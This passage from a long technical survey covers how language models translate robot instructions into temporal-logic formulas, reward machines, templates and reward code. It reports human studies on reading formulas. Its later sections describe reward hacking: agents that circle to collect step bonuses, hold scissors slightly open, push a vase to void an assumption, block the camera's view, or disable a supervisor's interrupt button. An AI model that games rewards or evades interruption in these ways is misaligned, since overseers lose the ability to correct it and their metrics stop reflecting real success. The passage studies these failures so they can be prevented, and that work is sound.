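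*What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* mentions other trivial reasons, such as formulas that are true of every system and constraints that no behaviour can meet. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity detection is largely automatic for temporal formulas, but nothing equivalent exists for the commands and test suites that decide whether a software agent has finished its work. In Ray's experiments, for example, one JSON checker accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, which looks perfect, but only because it couldn't parse any of them.

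### Could any policy satisfy the formula?

A satisfiable formula may not be *realisable*, meaning that some policy satisfies it whatever the surroundings do. For example, G(*asked* → *delivered*) requires the robot to deliver the cup in the same step that someone asks for it. Runs without requests satisfy this formula, but no policy can guarantee it, because the robot doesn't control when people ask and fetching a cup takes time.

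A program can treat this as a game in which one player chooses the requests and the other chooses the robot's actions. It then looks for a strategy that makes the robot win whatever the requests are. In the worst case, the computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, so engineers often restrict the kinds of formula they allow.

The answer also depends on the model of the surroundings. Suppose every route to the shelf passes so close to the vase that the arm must touch it. The cup formula is then unrealisable, but a program that uses a floor plan and ignores the arm's width will report that it is realisable. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually doesn't know in advance how the environment behaves, so engineers can run this check only on a simplified model or a simulator. If chance is involved, it is more useful to find the highest probability with which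 any policy satisfies the formula, which a program can compute from the transition probabilities.

### Choosing a rate of correct translation

None of these checks establishes that a formula matches the sentence. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, approach this problem statistically. The user chooses a target, such as 95% correct translations, and the system asks for help when the language models are too uncertain to meet it. It builds the formula one symbol at a time:

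1. GPT-4o receives the instruction and the formula so far, and answers ten times which symbol should come next. The system discards malformed answers and merges synonyms.
2. The system keeps every answer whose share of the remaining answers reaches a threshold. If there is only one, it becomes the next symbol.
3. If there are several, DeepSeek-V3 answers the same question, and the system keeps only the answers that pass the threshold for both models.
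4. If several answers still remain, the user picks one. If the right answer is missing, the user can stop the translation, which counts as a failure.

In the paper's example, the instruction is "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", and the model is sampled five times instead of ten. It returns "red box" twice, "red package" once, "green bottle" once and one malformed answer. Dropping the malformed answer and merging "red package" with "red box" gives "red box" a share of 75% and "green bottle" 25%. With a threshold of 30%, the system would choose the red box without querying the second model, but with a threshold of 20%, it would query it.

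The team sets the threshold using 200 practice tasks with known formulas. For each task, they record the lowest share that the correct symbol received at any step from either model. For a target of 95%, they choose a threshold that would have kept the correct symbol at every step in at least 191 of the 200 tasks. A target of 99% raises that to at least 199 tasks and requires a lower threshold, which also keeps more wrong answers, so the system requests help more often.

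The guarantee assumes that new tasks come independently from the same source as the practice tasks, and that the user always picks the right answer when the system offers it. The tests covered familiar tasks, such as moving boxes, and unfamiliar ones, such as relaying messages or greeting people.

| Target | Familiar: correct | Familiar: user needed | Unfamiliar: correct | Unfamiliar: user needed |
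|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar tasks, the system came very close to its targets with little help. Without the second model, it needed the user's help in 30% to 36.5% of tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it made many more mistakes but asked for help only slightly more often. If a wrong answer is the only one to pass the threshold, the system adds it to the formula without asking for help, so a low number of requests doesn't show that the translations are right.

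The target is also an average over tasks. A system could translate 95% of instructions correctly and still fail on most of those that contain a rare kind of prohibition. "Correct" means that the formula matches the reading of whoever wrote the reference formulas. In one instruction in the dataset, the robot must avoid a region until it reaches a street "while delivering" something. Sundarsingh and colleagues note that this has two readings and count one of them as an error. A user who meant that reading would get a wrong formula that is counted as a success.

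### What a proof about a formula covers

Even if the cup formula passes every check and a program proves that a policy satisfies it in a model of the kitchen, the proof applies only to the formula the language model wrote. If that formula ends the ban at delivery, the arm can knock over the vase on its way back without contradicting the proof.

The proof is about the symbol *vase*, so it applies to the real vase only if the labelling function also sets that symbol correctly. If the sensor behind the symbol covers only the gripper, the robot's elbow can push the vase off the table while *vase* remains false.

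In the experiments with *RM-VLM*, labels were a bigger problem than translation. Gemma found all the necessary propositions in every run and usually wrote the right reward machine. But it was least reliable at recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, which badly hurt performance on the one task that depends on these labels. Engineers can also look for such errors before training, but they have to compare the labels with true ones, because analysing the reward machine would not reveal the errors.

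## Can people tell whether the specification says what they meant?

Only the person who gave the cup instruction can judge whether the formula expresses what they meant. According to a seminar report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, researchers understand little about how to make this judgement reliable. Papers on temporal logic nevertheless often call formulas "interpretable", because every symbol has an exact meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. Three cited research on human understanding, and none tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

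### Reading and writing short formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They ran four rounds of tests over two years. The first, with 90 students, collected likely misunderstandings. The other three tested for those misunderstandings among 57 students, 29 researchers and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. All participants had encountered LTL before, and most of the researchers worked in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

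| Wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translating English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

In a third task, participants decided whether a given run satisfied a formula, and 82 of 728 answers (11%) revealed a misunderstanding.

A language model takes over the harder task, writing the formula, and leaves the person with the easier one. But the formulas in the study were short, typically about which of three coloured lights were on, and the commonest misunderstandings would also affect the cup formula:

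- *A missing "always".* Of the 398 formulas that participants wrote, 64 had an error of this kind, usually a missing G. In F(*held* ∧ F *shelved*) ∧ ¬*vase*, the ban on touching the vase covers only the first step. When reading formulas, people more often added an operator that wasn't there, so they might not notice that this one is missing.
- *"Until" without an end.* Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 thought that a U b could be true even if b never happens. On this reading, a robot that holds the cup forever satisfies *held* U *shelved*.
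- *"And" as "and then".* F(*held* ∧ *shelved*) requires both propositions to be true at the same step. Two students and two researchers confused "and" with "and then" in this way, and others made a similar mistake with "if … then".
- *"Eventually" as "the first time".* This misreading makes F(*held* ∧ (*held* U *shelved*)) look as if it forbids putting the cup down. Seventeen participants made this kind of mistake, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

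All the students took the same course at one university, and they were not supposed to use software to test what their formulas meant. With such software, some would probably have noticed their errors.

### Judging what a formula permits

Someone who can translate a formula into English may still not see everything it permits. Siu and colleagues tested this with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL formula that constrained the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some plan that satisfied it would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

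Participants were right in 45% of cases, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have been right a third of the time. But half of the formulas guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

The researchers presented each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (its correlation with score was 0.28). A follow-up paper from the same laboratory describes the experts as only marginally better than complete novices.

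The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. So an expert's confidence that a formula is correct is only weak evidence that it is.

Participants were usually right about formulas that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In the cup example, a reader might imagine a clean delivery, see that the formula permits it, and approve the formula even though it also lets the arm hit the vase on its way back.

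In the follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to get people to examine formulas more closely. Of the 55 participants, a control group only judged ten formulas as valid or invalid. Two other groups had to draw three winning runs before answering "valid" or one losing run before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program rejected any run that violated the formula.

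| | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judging only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing runs | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing runs, with a program checking them | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Guessing would have scored 50%, so these figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 45%. Without the program, 34% of the runs people drew did not satisfy the formula. Drawing three winning runs may also have made people focus on the good cases. One participant instead imagined a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught, which is a better way to find out what a formula permits.

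The formulas in both experiments were longer than the cup formula, which has nine symbols. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of length among formulas of 17 to 49 symbols, but one with nine may well be easier. The participants also judged an unfamiliar game, whereas people at home know their own kitchen and vase.

### Reading rewards

The closest evidence for reward functions comes from people writing them. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water is in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It should spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

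Each participant had to choose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry, and 0 otherwise, would have been correct. Everyone had to train at least three agents before submitting, but 53% of the submitted rewards still failed to express the task in at least one layout of the grid.

One participant chose these values:

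| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 per step. The food can be nine steps away, and an agent that walks that far has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way. Each number looks reasonable on its own, since being neither hungry nor thirsty gets the highest reward and being both gets the lowest. Like this participant, 83% of the group judged states one by one, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

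The cup template has the same problem. Its three rows have plain names and are easy to read, but their equal weights of 5 misleadingly suggest that the vase matters as much as the shelf. The planner in the earlier example went through the vase at any weight below about 800. The effect of the weights depends on units, distances and the planning horizon, and the table gives only the units.

An experiment in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) suggests that weighted combinations of reward terms are hard to judge even with a simulator. Participants set four weights for a robot arm, including one for its distance from a vase, and could watch the resulting motion. They worked faster and got better results when they chose weights for each environment separately and a program combined them than when they had to find one set of weights for all environments.

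A reader of reward code also needs information from outside the program, such as the learning algorithm's discount factor. The cup program's bonus of 5 is large enough to make the arm let go of the cup if the discount factor is 0.99. At 0.999, holding the cup above the shelf forever is worth almost 20, so hovering becomes the better choice even though the code is the same. A reader can check that the program penalises contact with the vase, but can't tell from the code alone whether the trained robot will avoid it.

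An explanation by the language model is no safe substitute, as GPT-4's wrong description of its angular-velocity term in the *Eureka* experiments showed.

A score based on example runs seems to help more. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), eleven practitioners chose between reward functions for the same food-and-water task. In one condition they saw only the functions, and in the other they also saw a score for how closely each function's ranking of sets of runs matched a person's. The score raised their success rate by 41%, and 82% preferred having it. The sample is small, but the result fits the view that people are better at judging outcomes than at judging the formulas meant to produce them.

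### Are reward machines any easier?

Creus Castanyer and colleagues say that in practice they find the reward machines ARM-FM generates "both interpretable and easily modifiable". This is their own impression, and they report no test in which other people read the machines.

The claim is plausible for small machines. Each state of the cup machine has a name, and a reader can trace a run through the states. ARM-FM also adds a sentence to each state describing what the agent should do next. But the published diamond machine still contains an error in its rewards, which these sentences would not have exposed because they don't describe rewards.

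Decision trees are diagrams, like reward machines, but they did not significantly improve accuracy in the experiment by Siu and colleagues. Participants disagreed about whether trees were the easiest or the hardest format. A reward machine may do better because it shows the order of events more directly. A simple, direct test would be to give people the cup machine and ask whether the robot may hit the vase after delivery.

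### Matching phrases to parts of the formula

Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, present a tool that shows which part of the sentence produced which part of the formula. For the cup, it might display:

| Phrase | Part of the formula |
|---|---|
| "pick up the cup, then put it on the shelf" | F(*held* ∧ F *shelved*) |
| "never touch the vase" | G ¬*vase* |

The user can edit, add or delete a row, and the language model then retranslates the whole sentence with the corrected rows in its prompt. In one test, the tool translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b), which requires both to be true all the time. After the part for "b holds as well" was corrected, it produced G(a → b).

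Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult. Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, translated 16 of them correctly on the first attempt. With at most three rounds of corrections per sentence, it translated 31 correctly.

Current models would need fewer corrections, but at least nine of the sentences were ambiguous, and better translation can't reveal which meaning the writer intended. One was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps". The expert meant that b must hold now or at the next step, but the tool's translation required b to hold exactly two steps later.

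Cosler and colleagues made the corrections themselves and knew the intended formulas, so the rise from 16 to 31 doesn't show that an ordinary user could do the same. If the second row for the cup contained ¬*vase* U *shelved*, the user would know where to look, but would still have to understand what U ("until") means.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the same idea by asking language models to briefly explain each part of the formula. It also discusses a program that draws formulas as timelines. Its research questions are about the accuracy and consistency of the translations, not whether readers understand the explanations.

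### Asking about a run instead of a formula

A user who can't read a formula containing "until" can still say whether the robot did something wrong. Suppose a language model has written two candidate specifications for the cup instruction, one that bans touching the vase permanently and one that bans it only until delivery. A program can search for a run that satisfies only one of them, such as {*held*}, {*shelved*}, {*vase*}. The user then only has to answer: "The robot put the cup on the shelf and hit the vase on its way back. Is that acceptable?"

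Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, build a whole method on such questions, using finite-trace LTL:

1. The user labels a few runs as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. A program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits these labels and picks one of the smallest as its hypothesis.
3. It compares the hypothesis with another formula on the list and looks for a run that satisfies only one of them. If there is no such run, the two formulas are equivalent, and it drops the other one without asking anything.
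4. Otherwise, the user labels the run, and the program deletes every formula that doesn't fit the answer.
5. The search ends when no remaining formula differs from the hypothesis.

In the paper's example, a robot should deliver each object before it picks up another. One candidate formula requires only that a delivery come at some point after every pickup. The program shows the user a run with two pickups and then one delivery, and the user's "no" eliminates that candidate. The search took 20 labels, or 16 if the user first gave the hint that a delivery should follow a pickup.

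The method found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs, which covered 36 targets. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when any sequence of events was possible, and 12.5 when it requested labels only for sequences that could occur in a given environment. Both averages include ten initial labels.

The users in this experiment were simulated and never made a mistake. If a real user had a 95% chance of getting each of 16 labels right, the chance of getting them all right would be only 44%, and a single wrong label deletes the intended formula from the list. When the program used wrong hints to narrow the search, it found the target in only 54% to 74% of runs. Roy and Huang leave tests with human users and unreliable labels to future work.

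The cup formula has size 8 by their measure, just above the largest targets they tested. A search up to size 9 produced 31 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Letting a language model propose ten candidates and asking only about their differences would take less computation, but the intended formula might not be among them. The same kind of question works for reward machines.

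### Watching the robot

People can also judge the trained or planned behaviour and correct it in words, as in Text2Reward and *Language to Rewards*. This works with every target form and doesn't require anyone to read code or logic. It can reveal conditions nobody had thought of, such as which way up a robot should lie.

However, a video shows only what one policy did, not everything the specification permits. If the arm withdraws on the side away from the vase, the viewer won't learn that the ban ended at delivery. After retraining, the arm may withdraw on the other side.

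Hurley and colleagues suggest generating edge cases automatically, using STL's robustness score to find runs that barely satisfy the formula. In the cup example, a program could show the gripper passing 3.1 centimetres from the vase, just over the formula's minimum of 3 centimetres. The vase's owner could then decide whether that is far enough.

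## What errors can an optimiser exploit in each form?

If neither the checks nor the reader catches a mistake, training starts on the wrong objective. The mistake does harm only if the optimiser can get more reward by exploiting it than by doing the task. Whether it can depends on rewards and durations as well as on the wording of the goal.

### Code that makes waiting profitable

Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 for shelving the cup, which ends the episode, and 0.02 for every step the gripper holds it. If γ is 0.99, holding the cup forever is worth 2, so the agent never shelves it, like the hovering arm in the reward-code example. Each extra step of waiting adds 0.02 and lowers the value of the later delivery by 1%, or 0.01. Shelving the cup earns more than holding it only if the holding bonus is below 0.01, or below 0.001 if γ is 0.999.

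A time limit doesn't remove the problem. If the episode lasts 400 steps, the best policy holds the cup until the last step and then shelves it. The success rate would be 100%, even though the person has to wait as long as possible for the cup.

An engineer might try to hurry the robot with a penalty of 0.02 per step instead. Suppose touching the vase ends the episode and carries no penalty of its own. The 200-step detour then has a return of about −1.6, while hitting the vase after five steps has a return of −0.1, so the robot learns to hit the vase as soon as it can.

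Language models do write rewards that an agent can exploit. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for DoorKey-8×8, a grid world in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. One program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting this reward and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

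The team calls this *reward flooding*. The other common failure was misunderstanding the environment's interface, for example by using the wrong number for an action. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent. Of these failures, only flooding clearly rewards an agent for doing the wrong thing.

To repair faulty programs, the system first trains an agent for 500 episodes. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the system warns Haiku of possible reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak. Haiku can revise the program up to three times before a full training run of 3,000 episodes. The table shows success rates on three of the tasks, averaged over ten seeds.

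| Task | No added reward | First program | After refinement | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor (fetch an object behind a locked door) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap (cross a room without touching lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

On LavaGap, the agent did best with no added reward. On DoorKey, success depended mostly on which program Haiku wrote. When the team trained agents with five programs, using five seeds for each, the choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success.

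The refinement prompt also listed common mistakes to avoid, and this list accounted for part of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues removed both the list and the warnings and gave Haiku only the scores, the rate fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. With the list but without the warnings, the rates were 87.6% and 70.7%.

A stricter comparison gave the model the list and a complete description of the interface from the start, and included two stronger models.

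| Model | DoorKey: first program | DoorKey: refined | KeyCorridor: first program | KeyCorridor: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Results varied so much between seeds that a real gain of 15 points could easily go undetected. But the first programs were already quite good, and none of the programs used for training contained an invalid action or a nonexistent field. A good prompt seems to prevent many of the errors that refinement would otherwise fix.

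The hacking rule also raised false alarms. In a small test with three seeds, switching it off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, apparently because it had prompted Haiku to change rewards that were working. On two running tasks, the environment had no yes-or-no measure of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero. As a result, the rule flagged hacking in every round, and Haiku removed useful reward terms. Detecting reward hacking this way requires a correct definition of success that is separate from the reward.

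### How often do agents game generated rewards?

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang and colleagues counted failures among the rewards that two systems generated for 20 tasks with simulated five-fingered hands. Both systems used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the reward code.

| System | High reward without doing the task | No useful learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 10.4% | 21.2% |
| URDP, which also tunes the weights statistically | 4.7% | 12.6% |

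In one task, two hands had to open a pair of scissors. The reward included a term for the scissors being open, so the agent held them slightly open and collected reward at every step without completing the task. In another task, the hands had to lift a pot. A term for the pot's upward speed seemed relevant but gave such a noisy signal that the agent failed to learn.

These rates cover all the rewards the systems generated. Eureka's search would discard most of the gamed ones, because its fitness function gives a low score to a policy that leaves the scissors nearly closed. An engineer without a fitness function can't filter them out this way. Gamed rewards are also harder to notice than rewards from which the policy learns nothing, because the return rises as it would in successful training instead of staying near zero.

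### What a template prevents

A reward template contains only penalties, so the robot can't increase its reward by holding the cup in front of the shelf. While it waits there, it keeps receiving a penalty for the remaining distance. The language model also can't add a bonus for every step forward.

The planner's short horizon gives less protection than one might expect. Suppose a planner that looks 20 steps ahead maximises the sum of the two rewards from the code example, 0.02 per step for holding the cup and 1 for shelving it. Without discounting, the best plan is to hold the cup for 19 steps and shelve it on the twentieth, for a total of 1.38. After executing the first step, the planner makes a new 20-step plan, which again leaves shelving until the last step, so the robot never shelves the cup.

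A short planning horizon rules out exploits that take long preparation. Suppose a printed marker shows the camera where the cup belongs on the shelf. Dragging the marker to the cup would bring the measured distance to zero, but the gripper would first have to leave the cup, which lowers the reward. If this takes five seconds and the planner plans only one second ahead, it won't find the exploit, though a reinforcement-learning agent might. A short horizon can also prevent the planner from finding the right behaviour.

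Badly balanced weights remain a problem, as with the soft penalty for the vase. Yang and colleagues published some training runs that used the same four reward terms with different weights, and the fitness score ranged from 0.19 to 0.46. The runs used reinforcement learning instead of MPC, but the terms were fixed, as in a template. Raising the weight on the object's position from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the score from 0.42 to 0.46, but raising the weight to 0.8 reduced the score to 0.38. Some of this variation may be chance, since each setting had only one training run.

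No weight can make up for a missing term. The vase row in the cup template measures the distance from the robot to the vase. If the cup sticks out ten centimetres beyond the gripper, the robot can knock the vase over with the cup while staying more than five centimetres away itself. The penalty is then zero, whether the weight is 5 or 5,000. If the cup is full of coffee and the template has no term for tilt, the planner can tilt the cup without penalty. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which chooses from a fixed pool of reward components and can't account for variables outside the pool, such as those describing fluids.

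### Reward machines with a paying loop

Suppose an engineer adds a reward of 0.2 to the cup machine for moving from Start to Grasped, to give the robot early feedback. The machine also returns to Start, with no reward or penalty, when the robot puts the cup down. This brings back the grasp-and-release loop from the first example of reward shaping. The robot never delivers the cup, because repeating the loop forever is worth 1.1, even if each round takes 20 steps, while grasping the cup once and shelving it 50 steps later is worth 0.81.

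Subtracting 0.2 whenever the robot puts the cup down nearly fixes this, but the agent still gains a little because the penalty comes later than the bonus and is discounted more. Potential-based shaping removes the remaining gain. With a potential of 0.2 for Grasped and 0 for the other states, the agent receives 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 for grasping the cup, loses 0.002 for each further step in Grasped, and loses 0.2 for putting the cup down. The table shows what the agent gains from one round in which it holds the cup for ten steps.

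| Rule | Return from one round |
|---|---|
| Bonus for the grasp only | 0.200 |
| Bonus for the grasp, equal penalty for putting the cup down | 0.019 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0 |

If the robot delivers the cup, the additions also cancel, and only the discounted reward of 1 remains. The shaping can still make learning much easier. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, trained agents to visit coloured squares in a grid in a set order without hitting walls. None of 28 agents learned a policy that satisfied the whole formula when they were rewarded only for satisfying it at the end, but all 28 did with potential-based shaping.

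### Steering towards a false label

Even after an engineer removes every loop that gives repeated reward, a reward machine can still advance at the wrong moment. Suppose *held* is true whenever the gripper closes within five centimetres of the cup. The robot can close its gripper beside the cup, which moves the machine to Grasped, and then shove the cup onto the shelf with its elbow. If a proper delivery takes 50 steps and this one takes 40, the return rises from 0.61 to 0.67, which is enough for an optimiser to prefer the shove.

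Some labelling errors are tolerable. Parac and colleagues learned reward machines from noisy labels, and their agents performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests agents by changing, with a fixed probability, one randomly chosen observation in a label. An agent can do little to cause such errors. But a vision model's errors depend on the image, so an agent can influence them by changing what the camera sees.

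Suppose a vision model falsely reports *held* in 1% of recorded images, all of which show the empty gripper directly in front of the cup. During training, the agent can learn to move its gripper there in every episode, so false reports become routine at the point where the reward depends on them. The belief tracking in *RM-VLM* would offer little protection because it uses error rates measured on earlier recordings.

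The agent can also exploit missed detections. If its arm sometimes blocks the camera's view of the vase, a route on which the arm always blocks the view looks perfectly safe. The agent can learn to prefer such routes without any notion of hiding, because it finds that they end in Failed less often.

### Satisfying a conditional by preventing its trigger

Bacchiani shows that training can produce policies that consistently satisfy an "if … then" formula vacuously, by avoiding its condition. In one experiment, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it. Stepping on a certain square, *act*, obliges it to visit another square, *reset*, later on:

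F *goal* ∧ G ¬*hole* ∧ G(*act* → F *reset*).

One route to the goal passes through both squares, and another of the same length avoids *act*. When policies were rewarded only for satisfying the formula, 44 of 50 left the last clause untested more often than comparable policies did. With potential-based shaping, the tendency reversed. In a taxi task with a similar maintenance clause, every trained policy avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit.

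Avoiding the condition that triggers a requirement may be what the designer wanted when the condition is entering a square on a lake, but it can be harmful when the condition is a request from a person in the kitchen. The formula G(*asked* → F *delivered*) requires every request to be followed eventually by a delivery. A later delivery also settles all earlier requests, so only the delivery after the last request of the evening matters. If each delivery succeeds with probability 0.95, a robot that responds to every request satisfies the formula with probability 0.95. If the robot instead goes to another room where it can't hear anyone, *asked* never becomes true and the formula is certain to be satisfied, so the policy most likely to satisfy it never serves anyone.

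An engineer could reward every delivery instead, but then the robot could earn reward through another loop, taking the cup away after each delivery so that the person has to ask again. A better fix is to keep the formula and add the condition that the robot stays within earshot.

### Breaking the assumption behind a guarantee

Some formulas include an assumption about the robot's surroundings. In *reactive synthesis*, a program constructs a controller that satisfies a formula whatever the surroundings do, which is often impossible without such an assumption. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) therefore presents a method that computes a suitable assumption and changes the goal to "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds". Robot specifications also take this form, for example in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of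 High-Level Specifications* (2024).

For the cup, an engineer might assume that the vase stays where it is, because the robot plans its route around it:

G ¬*moved* → (F(*held* ∧ F *shelved*) ∧ G ¬*vase*).

If the robot brushes the vase lightly, it violates the formula. If it pushes the vase off the table, *moved* becomes true, which makes the assumption false and the whole formula true, even if the robot never delivers the cup. If the careful route succeeds in 90% of runs and the push always works, an agent trained to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula learns to push the vase off the table.

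Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as none of the players gets injured, and then injures one. Their technical example shows that a controller can break an assumption simply by doing nothing. In the notation used here, it is

(G F *asked* ∧ G(*asked* → X(¬*asked* W *delivered*))) → G(*asked* → X *delivered*).

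W is a weaker form of "until" that is also true if the second event never happens, as long as the first condition always holds. The formula assumes that the person keeps asking for the cup but never repeats a request before the robot has delivered. Under these assumptions, the robot must deliver one step after every request.

If the robot never delivers anything, the person can either ask again after the first request, which breaks the assumption about repeated requests, or stay silent, which breaks the assumption that the requests continue. Either way, an assumption fails, so the formula is true.

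A restricted class of formulas called GR(1), for which synthesis is much faster, excludes this solution. Under GR(1), the robot loses if it violates a step-by-step requirement before its surroundings violate a step-by-step assumption. But the solution works again if the requirement is G(*asked* → F *delivered*). This formula requires delivery eventually but sets no deadline, so the robot can keep withholding the cup without violating the requirement at any particular step.

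Researchers have developed several defences:

- *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) excludes controllers that win by preventing the surroundings from meeting their assumptions.
- *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) computes the situations in which the system could break certain assumptions, so an engineer can inspect them.
- A test that Bloem and colleagues describe checks whether the surroundings can meet the assumption whatever the robot does. The vase assumption fails this test because the robot can push the vase. Bloem and colleagues consider the requirement rather strong.

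All of these need a model of how the robot and its surroundings interact, but an agent that learns by trial and error can find the push without one. For the vase, the simplest repair is to change the proposition to "someone other than the robot has moved the vase", if the camera images show whether the robot moved it.

### Loose propositions

Even a formula without conditionals can be satisfied in unintended ways if its propositions are too broad. The STL formula for the cup requires the cup to be within five centimetres of its place at some moment. The robot can hold the cup four centimetres in front of the shelf until the system measures its position, then drop the cup on the floor. Requiring the cup to stay within that distance for ten seconds would prevent the drop, but the robot could still hold the cup in mid-air, so the formula must also require that the gripper has let go.

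*vase* is defined as true when the robot touches the vase, so a robot that knocks the vase over with the cup still satisfies G ¬*vase*. The template and the cup machine have the same gap, as does the reward code, which tests for contact between `self.robot` and `self.vase`. Choosing another target form would not fix this, because all four wrongly count only the robot's direct contact as touching the vase.

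### What the structure changes

A reward machine or formula prevents some of the mistakes that are easy to make in code. In the cup machine, the robot gets its reward of 1 only once and nothing for waiting. An engineer also doesn't have to work out how large the penalty for the vase needs to be. Such errors can return when a program converts a formula into rewards, as in the example where discounting favoured the riskier route. But an engineer can correct the conversion once for all formulas, instead of checking the weights for every task.

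Bacchiani also provides evidence that an explicit prohibition can help. In a grid world designed for safety research, pressing a button disables the mechanism that a supervisor uses to interrupt the agent. With the ordinary task reward, the agent pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs. The other reward was based on a formula that included G ¬*button*, because someone had anticipated the problem. With that reward, the agent left the button alone in all 50 runs.

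Most of the remaining errors are in the propositions or in conditions that nobody wrote down. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly about language models, gives a general reason. An evaluator compresses a complicated goal into a simple score, so many behaviours get the same score, and a strong optimiser picks whichever is easiest. The cup machine compresses each step into one of eight labels, and a robot produces the same labels whether it carries a full cup upright or turns it over on the way. If turning the cup over saves a few steps, discounting gives the robot a higher return for spilling.

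One could argue that this makes the structured forms more dangerous, because the optimiser follows a precise formula even when it is wrong. Reward code often contains several rough terms that overlap, so if an engineer forgets the vase, a general penalty for moving objects or for jerky motion may still partly protect it. A formula protects the vase only if somebody has written that condition.

A formula can also stop guiding the robot after the first violation. If the arm brushes the vase in the first second, G ¬*vase* is false whatever happens next, and the reward machine is in Failed. Knocking the vase to the floor then makes no difference to the objective. If training episodes end in Failed, the policy also never learns what to do from there. Reward code that subtracts 3 for every step of contact would still give the robot an incentive to pull its arm back.

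Bloem and colleagues describe the same problem in a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, the assumption is false, so a controller that stops serving all planes still satisfies its specification. They discuss controllers that keep violations as small as possible, for example by counting the steps at which a rule is broken. For the vase, counting steps would favour ending the contact quickly. But a brief hard blow would then count as a smaller violation than a long gentle touch, unless an engineer also chose a weight for the force of the contact.

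## How do the forms compare on the same tasks, and what do combinations gain?

Ma and colleagues compared reward code and reward templates on the same tasks, using Eureka for the code and their own version of *Language to Rewards* for the templates.

### Templates against free-form code

Ma and colleagues wrote one template for each of the simulator's nine standard tasks and one shared template for the 20 tasks with two five-fingered hands. They built the terms from parts of the tasks' human-written rewards wherever they could. GPT-4 produced 16 rewards in each of five attempts per task, and PPO trained the policies, as it did for Eureka.

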